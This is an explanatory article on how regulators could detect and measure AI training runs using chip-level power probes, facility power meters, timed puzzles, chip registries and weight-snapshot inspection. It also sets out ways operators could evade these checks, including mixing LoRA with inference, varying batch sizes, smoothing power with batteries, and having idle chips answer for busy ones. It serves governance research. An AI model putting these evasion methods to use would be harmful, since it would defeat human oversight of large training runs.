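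This rule raised detection to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp had designed it for this one disguise. They also chose its threshold to avoid any false alarms on their own recordings. The rule did cause false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others. They did not test the rule against an operator who knew about it. Hiding the dip may not be easy, though, since breaking the update into pieces did not help it evade detection by the forest.

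Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much the disguises slowed training on four of the models. The number of real training tokens per second fell by between 28% and 69%, and at the upper end training would take 3.3 times as long. The loss depended heavily on the model, and mixing LoRA with inference slowed training by 69% on the smallest of the four and 34% on the largest. The inference in these mixtures was a decoy, so an operator with paying customers to serve would lose less. LoRA also restricts how far the model can change, which makes it better suited to adapting a finished model than to building a new one.

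#### From one chip to a data center

The experiment covered one GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp have not yet shown that the detector works on other chips. Their inference workloads only ran forward passes over existing text, while a chatbot also writes its replies token by token. Every training trace contained at least one complete update, but a large model's training step could last longer than the five-second trace. A permanent probe could record for longer.

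A verifier would need a probe on every chip it wanted to check, access to the inside of the servers, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. Operators may also object to how much a probe could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover neural networks' structure and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text.

### The rhythm of a whole data center

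A single meter on a data center's power supply would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether such a meter could still detect training. It might take about ten readings a second, a millionth as many as the probe on the H200, and it would measure the total power of all the chips behind it.

Training spread over many chips produces a regular power cycle that remains visible when the chips' power draws are added together. In synchronous training, all the chips compute a forward and backward pass, then exchange gradients before any of them continues. They draw about 30% less power during the exchange than during the computation, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Kimpson and colleagues expect the power used for inference to fluctuate without a steady rhythm, because customers' requests start and finish at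 irregular times. The training cycle is hard to see on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. On one A100, it changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

The rhythm drifts, because one slow chip delays the whole run. Overheating or a congested network can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch wanders:

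1. The meter records total power 20 times a second for five minutes. A program subtracts the average, which leaves the fluctuations.
2. The program cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
3. For each frame, it calculates how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency. It keeps 23 narrow bands between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
4. It compares each band with the others in its frame. The contrast of a band is L = ln(S/M), where S is the band's strength and M is the median strength of all 23. A band three times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 1.1.
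5. It finds the best path through the frames, choosing one band in each. A path's score is the sum of its contrasts, minus one point for every band that it moves up or down between frames, divided by the number of frames.
6. It raises an alarm if the best score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set this at about 0.91, which 1% of simulated recordings without a dominant training run exceeded.

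If k is the band chosen in frame j, written k(j), the score in step 5 is

V = (1/36) × max [ Σ L(k(j), j) − Σ |k(j) − k(j−1)| ],

where the maximum is over all possible paths. An efficient procedure called the Viterbi algorithm finds it without checking every path separately.

Suppose a run slows down slightly after the first of three frames. One band has contrasts of 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and its neighbor has 0.1, 1.9 and 2.1. A path that stays in the first band totals 2.5. A path that moves to the neighbor after the first frame totals 2.0 + 1.9 + 2.1 − 1 = 5.0, where the 1 is a penalty for moving, so the program follows the run to its new speed. Without the penalty, a path could jump to the strongest band in each frame, and random noise would also get high totals.

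#### Detection in simulated recordings

Operators keep recordings from real facilities private, so Kimpson and colleagues generated artificial ones. Their model of training uses published measurements of chips and data centers. They built their model of inference from descriptions of how serving systems work, and have not compared it with measured power. Each simulated facility had one dominant job, either training or inference, with 90% of the peak AI power, alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs.

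When the operator didn't try to hide, the tracker detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with severe drift. A simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs that didn't drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a full cycle evens out the variation within it. At their default settings, the H100's power sensor and DCGM are too slow for this, so an ordinary power log would probably miss the cycle even if every entry were accurate.

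#### Hiding the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight classes of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all. In 43 of those settings, the tracker detected at least 95% of five-minute recordings. Adding irregular idle time hid up to 24% of recordings, but each token then took about 2.6 times as long to process.

Only extreme variation in the amount of work between weight updates hid most recordings. One form hid 55% of them and another hid 73%. The chips keep working at full speed, but the model learns less from each token. Kimpson and colleagues explain this with an existing model of how training progress depends on batch size. If a step averages the gradients from B small batches, it makes about

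B / (B + N)

of the progress of an ideal step, where N measures how noisy the gradients are. They measured N at about 14 in their own runs. A step on 8 batches then makes 36% of the ideal progress, and a step on 64 makes 82%. Eight times as much data gives only 2.3 times as much progress, so a schedule that includes some very large steps wastes data.

They measured the extra computing by training a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The disguise that hid 55% of recordings needed 267% more computing than undisguised training to reach the same loss. The more effective disguise, which hid 73%, needed only 93% more, or 81% more after they tuned the training settings for it. Gargiulo and Kulp report slowdowns instead, and a 69% loss of speed is equivalent to 226% more chip time. It is unknown whether a frontier model, which has thousands of times as many weights, would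 need a similar amount of extra computing.

#### Watching for a day

An operator has to escape detection throughout a run that lasts weeks or months, so Kimpson and colleagues also simulated whole days. A day contains 288 five-minute windows. For each window, the verifier calculates p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a dominant training run that scored at least as high. It converts p into

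e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the values of e together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window in the top 1% has an e of 5, and five of these in a row are enough for an alarm. A typical window, with a p of 0.5, has an e of about 0.7 and so reduces the product. If the facility is honest and its windows are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

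This test caught every run that used the 55% disguise within six hours. Of 200 runs that used the 73% disguise, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the 26 runs that escaped, the product did not tend to grow, so running the test longer would not have caught them. The disguise also worked much better at some training rhythms than at others. The simulation chose rhythms at random, but an operator that knew the detector could choose a favorable one, so the test would probably catch fewer than 87% of that operator's runs within a day.

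### Other work with a steady rhythm

The guarantee about false alarms fails if an honest facility has a steady rhythm of its own, because its windows would then score highly again and again. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with five simulated loads that trained no model:

- a non-AI program that repeats a cycle;
- a power controller that switches back and forth;
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts;
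- a program that calculates gradients but never uses them;
- a program that performs complete training steps and then discards the update.

They replaced the tracker's single score with three more elaborate classifiers, each of which separated ordinary training from inference perfectly. But all three mislabeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Real inference could cause the same mistake. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that only process prompts and bulk jobs such as large evaluations.

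A more detailed sensor wouldn't distinguish training from the program that discards its updates. The program does the same work as training, so it draws the same power, and even a probe on each chip would record the same optimizer dips. Kimpson and colleagues don't regard this program as a threat, since an operator that is hiding training gains nothing by imitating it. But the program's existence means an alarm can establish only that the chips followed a schedule typical of training.

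A verifier could list each facility's innocent sources of periodic signals, much as gravitational-wave astronomers list the vibrations and electrical hums of their own detectors. Compiling the list would require access to the facility, and an operator that knew the list could run its training at one of the listed frequencies.

The simulations don't show whether training would be detected at a company that runs a popular chatbot and trains on a tenth of its capacity. Kimpson and colleagues tested dominant runs with a smaller share of the power, and the tracker detected them all, but the rest of the power went to other training and fine-tuning jobs. In a separate test, unrelated work drew half of the power and the classifiers detected the training every time, but a small run among heavy inference would be harder to detect.

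The simulations also leave out large-scale energy storage. A battery between the chips and the meter could charge while the chips exchange data and discharge while they compute, so the meter would record a flat load. The battery might be there for an innocent reason, because electricity grids benefit when data centers smooth their demand. The verifier could place another meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which would charge and discharge in step with the chips' activity. If the batteries were inside the racks, the meters would have to be there too.

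### Measuring the size of a run

A facility may be allowed to do some training, so the verifier also needs to know how large a detected run is, which the rhythm doesn't show. Total energy gives some indication of size, but Kimpson and colleagues showed in their paper on energy totals that an operator can hide a lot of work within a plausible total.

An outside sensor might narrow that margin by measuring the chip's clock speed. The energy of an operation grows with the square of the chip's voltage, and the voltage generally rises with clock speed. If the voltage can vary by ±10%, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing an antenna beside the rack, because a circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency.

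If a verifier could also re-run the declared work and knew the clock speed, the most work an operator could hide would fall from a calculated 1.16 times the chip's capacity to 0.34. Without the clock speed, it would stay at about 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use. An outside power meter would also add uncertainty that the laboratory figures exclude, because it measures losses in power conversion and cooling as well as the chip's power use.

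### Timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues proposed a method that needs no sensor at the site. The verifier sends a chip a puzzle over the network, checks the answer and measures how long it took. Other work on the chip should delay the answer. They designed four probes, each of which tests a different part of the chip:

- In a hash search, the chip looks for a number whose hash, combined with a random value from the verifier, falls below a target. It can only keep guessing, while the verifier needs a single hash to check the answer.
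- In repeated squaring, the chip squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeats this many times. Each step needs the previous result, so adding more compute lanes doesn't speed up the sequence.
- In a matrix search, the chip multiplies large pseudorandom matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target. This loads the matrix units that AI work relies on.
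- In a memory test, the chip stores a large block of random data in advance. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a hash that the chip can calculate quickly only if the block is still in its own memory.

Checking a matrix product takes much less computation than calculating it. To test whether AB = C for n×n matrices, the verifier chooses a random vector v of zeros and ones and compares A(Bv) with Cv. This takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. With exact arithmetic, a wrong C passes one check with probability at most 1/2 and five independent checks with probability at most 1/32.

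#### What the answers show about spare capacity

Suppose an idle chip makes R guesses per second in a hash search, and each guess succeeds with probability p. The chip takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average to find an answer. If other work halves the guessing rate, the average time doubles, so the verifier can use the average time to estimate how much of the chip was available.

The time to solve a puzzle varies randomly, with a standard deviation as large as the average. Over 20 puzzles, the average is uncertain by about 22%. Reducing this to 5%, which would be enough to notice that a tenth of the chip was busy, takes about 400 puzzles, or more than an hour at ten seconds each. Repeated squaring has much steadier times, but other work slows it only if it competes for the chip's ordinary compute lanes.

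Monfared and colleagues ran the probes alongside language models on a T4, an older and smaller data-center chip, and an H100. Larger models slowed the hash and matrix searches more. The memory test on the H100 used a 60-gigabyte block, and answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's memory instead of the chip's. A model with 72 billion weights pushed part of the block out of the chip's memory and noticeably delayed the answers.

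Quick answers are stronger evidence than slow ones. An operator can delay an answer but can't make the chip solve a puzzle faster than the hardware allows, so a quick answer to a puzzle that fills the chip shows that the chip was doing little else at that moment. A slow answer could result from training, inference, a busy network or a deliberate delay. The only competing AI work in these tests was inference on existing language models, so the results don't show whether training would produce a different pattern of delays.

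An operator could also pause other work whenever a puzzle arrived and resume it afterward. Sending puzzles continuously would prevent this but take up the chip's capacity. In the overhead tests, continuous puzzles used more power and slowed the language models.

The memory test has little effect on speed because the chip only has to respond occasionally, at random intervals of up to two minutes in the experiment. However, the test takes up memory. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so a 60-gigabyte block leaves 20. At 16 bits per weight, that holds at most 10 billion weights with nothing else in memory, and training also needs room for gradients. The test is therefore better suited to a rule that certain chips must stand idle or run only small models than to a rule about what busy chips may do.

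An operator with two identical chips could have the idle one answer for the busy one. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to identify the model of chip that produced an answer, but these differences don't distinguish two chips of the same model, and the researchers treat this form of cheating as out of scope. Sending puzzles to every chip at once would make the cheating harder. Firmware that ran the puzzle itself and signed the result would also help, but the researchers designed their probes for cases where nobody can trust the firmware.

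The researchers did not set thresholds for these probes or measure how often they would give a wrong result. They describe the probes as indicators of use, not proofs.

### How the three methods compare

| | Probe on each GPU | Meter on the facility | Timed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fluctuations in current within a training step | Rhythm of total power | Time taken to answer |
| Tested on | One H200 | Simulated power | A T4 and an H100 |
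| What the verifier must trust | The probe and its connection | The meter, and that no chips draw power from elsewhere | Its own clock, the network delay, and that the intended chip answered |
| Access needed | Inside every server | The electricity supply | Permission to run puzzles on the chips and, for the memory test, to reserve memory |
| What defeats it | LoRA mixed with inference, in part | Extreme variation in work per update, energy storage, or training without a steady rhythm | An identical idle chip, or a pause in other work |
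| Other causes of an alarm | Programs with similar dips in current | Any work with a steady rhythm | Any other work on the chip |

The facility meter needs the least access but has the weakest evidence, because nobody has tried it on a real data center. The probe has the best experimental support but would take the most work to install. A verifier could use the meter to choose which facilities to examine more closely, then attach probes to a sample of their chips.

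Using both instruments could make evasion harder, because the disguise that worked best against the facility tracker changes when weight updates happen but doesn't remove them. Each update might still cause a dip that a probe could record. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test that disguise, and Kimpson and colleagues did not test LoRA mixed with inference, so it is unknown whether one schedule could defeat both instruments. A verifier also shouldn't multiply the odds from the two as if they were independent, because both measure the electricity used by the same chips, and an honest job with a training-like cycle could trigger both for the same reason. Network taps, which record the data passing between chips, would give a different kind of evidence.

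## What happens when the work is split across chips, jobs or providers?

A verifier that recognized training on every chip would still have to work out which chips were training the same model. Legal thresholds apply to a whole model, while a usage record like the one for chip 0417 covers one chip for one hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips would leave about 28 million such records, and even if all of them were accurate, none would contain the run's total.

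Let cᵢ be the operations in record i, and let xᵢ be 1 if that hour of work belonged to the project in question and 0 if it did not. The verifier wants the project's total,

Σ cᵢxᵢ.

The chips measure every cᵢ but not xᵢ, which has to come from another record. That record depends on how the operator has divided the work.

| How the work is split | Record that would join the parts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
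| Many chips in one cluster | Which chips each job used, and the traffic between chips | The operator's scheduling software; the chips and network switches |
| One long run reported as many short ones | The ancestry of the model's weights | The operator, in its saved copies of the weights |
| One project spread over several cloud providers | The customer's identity and ownership | Each provider, for its own customers only |
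| Work moved to chips that keep no records | A register of chips, and electricity use | Chip makers, dealers, customs authorities and power companies |

### Many chips in one cluster

The logs of 10,000 chips that each ran for 116 days may come from one 10²⁶ FLOP run or from a hundred smaller ones. The data center's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records which chips worked on which job. But the operator controls the scheduler and could enter one run as a hundred jobs.

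Traffic between chips is harder to relabel. A verifier could link any two chips that exchanged more than a set amount of data and treat chips linked directly or through others as one group. Chips that trained a model together would fall into the same group, and a run confined to one group could not have used more operations than the group's total. If the 10,000 chips fell into 100 separate groups of 100, each group could have contributed at most 10²⁴ FLOP to a model. NVIDIA's traffic counters report how many bytes a chip sent and received, but the log would also need to identify the chip at the other end.

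A connected group doesn't prove that there was one large run, because chips in a data center often share storage and chips serving a large model also exchange data. If the verifier sets the limit too low, every chip in the building joins one group, and if the limit is too high, a genuine run is split into several groups. The ceiling also fails if the operator carries weights from one group to another through storage.

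Hashes of the weights do not identify the group either. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide its weights into shards and put one on each chip. The hash of one shard does not match the hash of another or show how many others exist. Developers often train several copies of a model side by side, so some chips do hold identical shards. But the weights change at every step, and Shavit's design takes snapshots at random moments, so even those hashes would rarely match.

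Rahman and Tajdari's forest classifier used telemetry to detect at least 99.6% of training on several chips in one server, but it did not establish which chips belonged to which run.

### One long run reported as many short ones

Long training runs often stop and restart. When a chip fails, the developer reloads the latest saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and continues from there. So a log that lists 116 one-day jobs on 10,000 chips is not suspicious. Each job uses about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, but together they reach 10²⁶. A job that starts from yesterday's weights performs the same operations as a job of the same size that starts a new model.

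The ancestry of the weights distinguishes the two. If each job's record included a hash of the weights it started from and a hash of the weights it produced, the verifier could link any job whose starting hash matched an earlier job's final hash. The running total after job k would be

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ + Fₖ,

where Fₖ is the number of operations in job k. In this example the total passes 10²⁵ on the twelfth day. If a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, the new total should include both histories but count any shared ancestor only once.

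The chain breaks whenever the file changes between jobs. Converting the weights to another number format changes the hash, and so does dividing them among a different number of chips. Developers have ordinary reasons to do both, so the record would have to list each change and the program that made it. A job with no declared parent is also a problem, because the operator may have left the parent out. The verifier would need some assurance that the job started from random numbers, which an agreed random seed could provide.

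The operator holds the checkpoints and can store them at little cost. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, so daily copies for 116 days would total about 23 terabytes, plus the optimizer's values. Shavit would require developers to keep intermediate weights as part of a training transcript. If chips signed hashes of weight snapshots, leaving out a stage of training would be harder, because the operator would have to match every logged hash to a declared training history.

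### One project spread over several cloud providers

A cloud provider has records that the chips do not, such as who pays the bill, which chips the customer rented, and when. The provider can therefore add up a customer's work even if the customer labels it as a hundred unrelated jobs. Rahman and Tajdari quote a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues that describes compute providers as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of rules on AI.

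A provider sees only what happens in its own data centers, so a customer could rent chips from five companies and stay below a reporting threshold at each. Rahman and Tajdari call this compute structuring, a term that resembles the name for splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. They cite Seferis and Fist, who argued in 2025 that providers can detect it. The argument depends on each provider reliably recognizing which of its own customers are training. Some common body would then have to collect the providers' reports, identify accounts that belong to the same customer or to customers working together, and add up their computing use.

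Suppose a customer splits a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP equally among five providers. Each part is 3 × 10²⁴, so the common body must receive at least four reports before the total exceeds 10²⁵. If each provider independently has a 99% chance of recognizing the training, the chance of at least four reports is

5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01 + 0.99⁵ ≈ 99.9%.

If disguise lowers each provider's chance to 60%, the result falls to about 34%. These probabilities are invented, although Rahman and Tajdari's forest detected one unfamiliar disguise in only 59% of 30-second windows. Providers' errors may also be correlated, because a disguise that gets past one classifier will often get past a similar one.

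A regulator could add up all the computing that each customer rents, whether or not it looks like training. The customer could not have used more than this total for training, but the method would also flag companies that use a lot of computing to run popular chatbots. The regulator would still need to know who each customer is. If one customer rented chips through five companies with different names, only records of ownership or control would link them.

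#### How loosely connected the sites can be

Splitting a run among distant sites is practical only if the sites can work together over ordinary network connections. If two sites each train a copy of a model with 100 billion weights and exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary training, each sends the other 200 gigabytes per step at 16 bits per value. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange takes 16 seconds. If the computation for each step takes one second, the chips compute for only 1 of every 17 seconds, or about 6% of the time.

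Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains its own copy for K steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. With the same link, the share of time spent computing is

K / (K + 16),

which is 86% for K = 100 and 97% for K = 500. Compressing the data, or continuing to compute during the exchange, reduces the loss further. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may give less progress per token than ordinary training. The formula does not include that cost, which only experiments can measure.

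In late 2024, Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. It reported that the chips were in productive use 83% of the time, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or less than 1% of the EU's threshold. Researchers at Google reported in 2025 that a well-tuned version of low-communication training scaled better with model size than ordinary training did, though their models were far smaller than the most advanced ones. These results show that the method works, but not how large a run could get. A company that owns several large data centers and leases fast links between them would face fewer obstacles than a project that borrows computers around the world.

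Low-communication training makes traffic between sites weaker evidence of training. With K = 500, each site in the example sends 200 gigabytes about every nine minutes, or roughly 34 terabytes a day. A cloud provider would see this volume at its end of the connection, but if the customer encrypts the data, the provider cannot tell that they are changes to a model's weights. The volume and regular timing might still look unusual.

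The chips at each site still go through the training cycle together, so the signals that reveal training inside one data center should remain. This supports Seferis and Fist's reliance on each provider to recognize training. But a site that does a fifth of the work produces a smaller signal, which is easier to miss among other customers' jobs.

### What the US remote-access rule requires

The US government now requires companies to keep some of the records that would link work at different data centers, though for export control. Its rule on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent certain foreign companies from using data centers abroad to get computing power from advanced chips they could not import freely. It covers companies headquartered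 in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in those places.

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), the Bureau's measure of the combined speed of a group of chips. The threshold equals the maximum speed of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 750 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 154 days and 10²⁶ in a little over four years.

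The law firms that have summarized the rule describe four kinds of record:

| Record | Who must produce or keep it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The data center carries them out; the supplier must obtain and keep information about them | Whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer |
| Notice to the recipient | The supplier | A warning that a later change to a restricted use needs a license |
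| Report on recommender systems | The supplier, for the Bureau | The customer, the TPP provided and the checks performed |
| Monthly report | The supplier, for chips sent without a license to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date |

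*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the customer checks and monthly reports, and *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) describes the contents of the recommender report. If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt. This gives data centers a commercial reason to keep customer records.

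None of the four records comes from a chip or lists the operations a customer performed. Katten advises data centers to track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers and to obtain statements about how customers will use it, including for training. This advice goes further than the duties the firm describes in the rule.

Parts of the rule still depend on what the chips are doing. One exclusion covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content. A chip that ranks products and a chip that runs a language model could have the same utilization, so the exclusion rests largely on what the customer tells the data center. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries who train models for companies inside them. Even a perfect record of such a training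 run would not show who commissioned it.

The threshold applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that divides its capacity among its own connected sites would still have to count the total. It is less clear how the threshold applies when a customer rents chips from unconnected providers and uses its own software to train one model on all of them. The sites might then operate as a whole without the providers knowing.

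The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A bill to give the Bureau clearer authority has not become law.

### Chips that keep no records

An operator could also move work to chips that write no log. When Shavit published his proposal in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features it requires. He warned that it might be impossible to retrofit the older chips, or even to find them all. Developers can also train on consumer graphics cards, though less efficiently.

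Unlogged chips limit what a verifier can claim, even if every other chip's records are perfect. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, about 320 of them could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a year, and about 3,200 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the same time.

Some chips might be exempt from logging by design. Owners also use AI chips for climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an exempt job. He concluded that some chips would have to go without weight-logging firmware until better methods existed, and that the guarantee would cover only the chips an operator agreed to have monitored. Verifiers could then press operators to include more chips over time. Recent classifiers separate training from ordinary scientific work fairly well, which weakens Shavit's reason for exempting so many chips. But they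 don't detect disguised training well enough to remove that reason. For chips used in education and small-scale research, Shavit suggested limiting how they connect to one another.

When work is split up, the missing record is a list of the chips that exist. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the few companies that make them, then having inspectors check serial numbers to confirm that each chip's registered owner still has it. The monthly reports under the US remote-access rule would add to this list, but only for certain sales in five countries. Importing countries can collect similar information. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

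Electricity use is a useful cross-check for large sites. At 700 watts each, 3,200 H100s draw about 2.2 megawatts before cooling, while 320 draw about 220 kilowatts, which an inspector could more easily mistake for the load of an ordinary business.

### How many chips would an inspector have to check?

A verifier with a list of the chips can catch a large run by examining only a sample, because the run must use many chips or occupy a few for a long time. Shavit calculated how many chips it would need to sample. An inspector confirms each sampled chip's serial number, reads its stored weight hashes and checks it for tampering. If we assume every log is genuine, the tampering check would find nothing, but Shavit's formula still gives the number of logs to read.

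The verifier should inspect at least

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

chips in each monitoring period, where

q = [H / (aTC)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)).

Shavit's example is a projected language model with 280 billion weights, modeled on Chinchilla, which the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
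| H | The size of the run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | The most that one chip can compute in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (an H100 at 16 bits) |
| T | The length of the run | 365 days |
| C | The number of chips that the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | The average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | The length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

1. The run needs H/a, or about 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, that is 314 chips.
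2. Those 314 chips are 0.314% of the operator's 100,000.
3. A chip saves three snapshots in 30 days on average. Because their timing is random, the chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.
4. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is therefore q = 0.00314 × 0.95, or about 0.3%.
5. The chance that n inspections all miss the run is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 10% when n is about 771.

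The verifier would inspect about 64 chips a month, which over a year is less than 1% of the operator's chips. The inspections would have only a 17% chance of finding the run in any one month, but a 90% chance over the whole year.

Shortening the run doesn't help the operator much. Finishing in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, and the verifier would then need about 758 inspections a year instead of 771. Using fewer chips for longer leaves fewer to find but gives inspectors more time to find them.

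Other changes affect the number of inspections more. If chips saved a snapshot every 100 days on average instead of every ten, many would have none when inspected, and the verifier would need about 2,830 inspections. If the operator used 8-bit arithmetic and each chip computed twice as fast, the run would need half as many chips and the verifier would need about 1,540 inspections. Shavit assumes that every chip works at its maximum speed and that dividing the work causes no loss. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to detect.

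The 90% chance applies to a run that continues to at least twice the threshold, H. A snapshot taken before the run passes H doesn't show a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore counts only the snapshots from a second stage of H more operations. A verifier who wanted the same chance of catching a run that had just reached 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have to halve H in the formula, which again gives about 1,540 inspections.

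#### When several operators share a run

The calculation assumes that one operator did all the work. If ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, divided the same run equally, each would use about 31 chips, and a verifier who inspected 771 chips at only one company would have a 20% chance of finding any of the 31. Shavit calls splitting a run this way collusion and considers it a particular danger in international agreements, where a government could force several of its companies to take part.

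His solution is to monitor all operators and treat their chips as one stockpile. In this example, the verifier would inspect about 7,700 of the million chips each year. Each company's chips would be sampled at the same rate as before, so the companies would gain nothing by colluding if all of them were in the program. But a company outside the program could do its share of the work unobserved.

Shavit assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Catching a run of this size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021 to check nuclear sites. The number of inspections grows almost in proportion to the stock, so a current estimate would need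 a current chip count.

#### What a sampled record has to show

The formula treats a chip from the run as caught once an inspector finds one of its snapshots, which assumes that the inspector can tell what the snapshot came from. If only half of the relevant snapshots could be traced to a large run, q would halve and the number of inspections needed would double. If none could, no number of inspections would be enough. Most proposals describe logs of operation counts and utilization, which would leave the verifier close to the last case because an entry would not show which model the chip had worked on.

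The formula also doesn't account for false positives. In the example, 771 inspections find an average of 2.3 chips from the prohibited run. If inspectors misjudged 3% of the other chips, they would also wrongly accuse the operator over about 23 of them.

A weight hash is more useful than a utilization figure because it matches only one set of weights, so the verifier can ask the operator for the shard behind the hash and confirm that it is the right one. But Shavit describes the shard on its own as useless to the verifier, since it does not show how much training came before it or what data the developer used. The operator would also have to supply a training transcript, which includes the data, settings and intermediate weights, and the verifier would need a way to check that this training produced the shard.

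## Can a record be checked by re-running the work it describes?

The most direct way to check whether a claimed training history produced a set of weights is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. Shavit built his 2023 proposal around this test. Researchers have since tried to make the repetition exact, check it without seeing the operator's data, and apply the test to inference.

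### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware freezes the chip briefly and copies the shard of weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses a server, the chip can't continue until the server acknowledges the hash.
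3. For every model it trains, the operator stores a training transcript, which contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of these files.
4. An inspector reads the snapshot hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the operator must identify the transcript that accounts for it.
5. The operator loads the transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both parties trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster checks the files against their hashes, re-runs selected segments of the training and reports whether the results match.
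6. The cluster then checks the agreed rules, for example by adding up the operations or testing the finished model on a benchmark. The verifier learns the answers without seeing the data or the weights.

The snapshots must come at random times, because an operator that knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Frequent snapshots slow training, since chips that train a model together may all have to wait while one of them takes its snapshot. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, 10,000 chips take 1,000 a day. If each took one second and every chip waited, the run would lose about 1.2% of its time.

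The firmware also has to find the weights in memory. Shavit suggests logging the chip's machine code along with the snapshot, so that the verifier can later work out where the program kept its weights. A more intrusive option is to have the chip run only programs already approved by a server the verifier trusts.

### Accounting for weights

Even with each weight rounded to one bit, a shard of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values, so a particular shard is extremely unlikely to arise by accident. But training again with the same data, settings and seed gives nearly the same shard. The verifier can therefore ask the operator how it produced the shard, re-run that training, and check whether the weights nearly match. With a utilization figure, the verifier could only judge whether the operator's explanation was plausible.

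An accepted transcript provides much of the information that counters don't record. A verifier can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the number of tokens, see from the settings how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and follow the chain of weights back to the start of the run. The test also covers inference. A chip that serves a chatbot holds a finished model's weights, and the operator can account for them with the transcript of that model's training.

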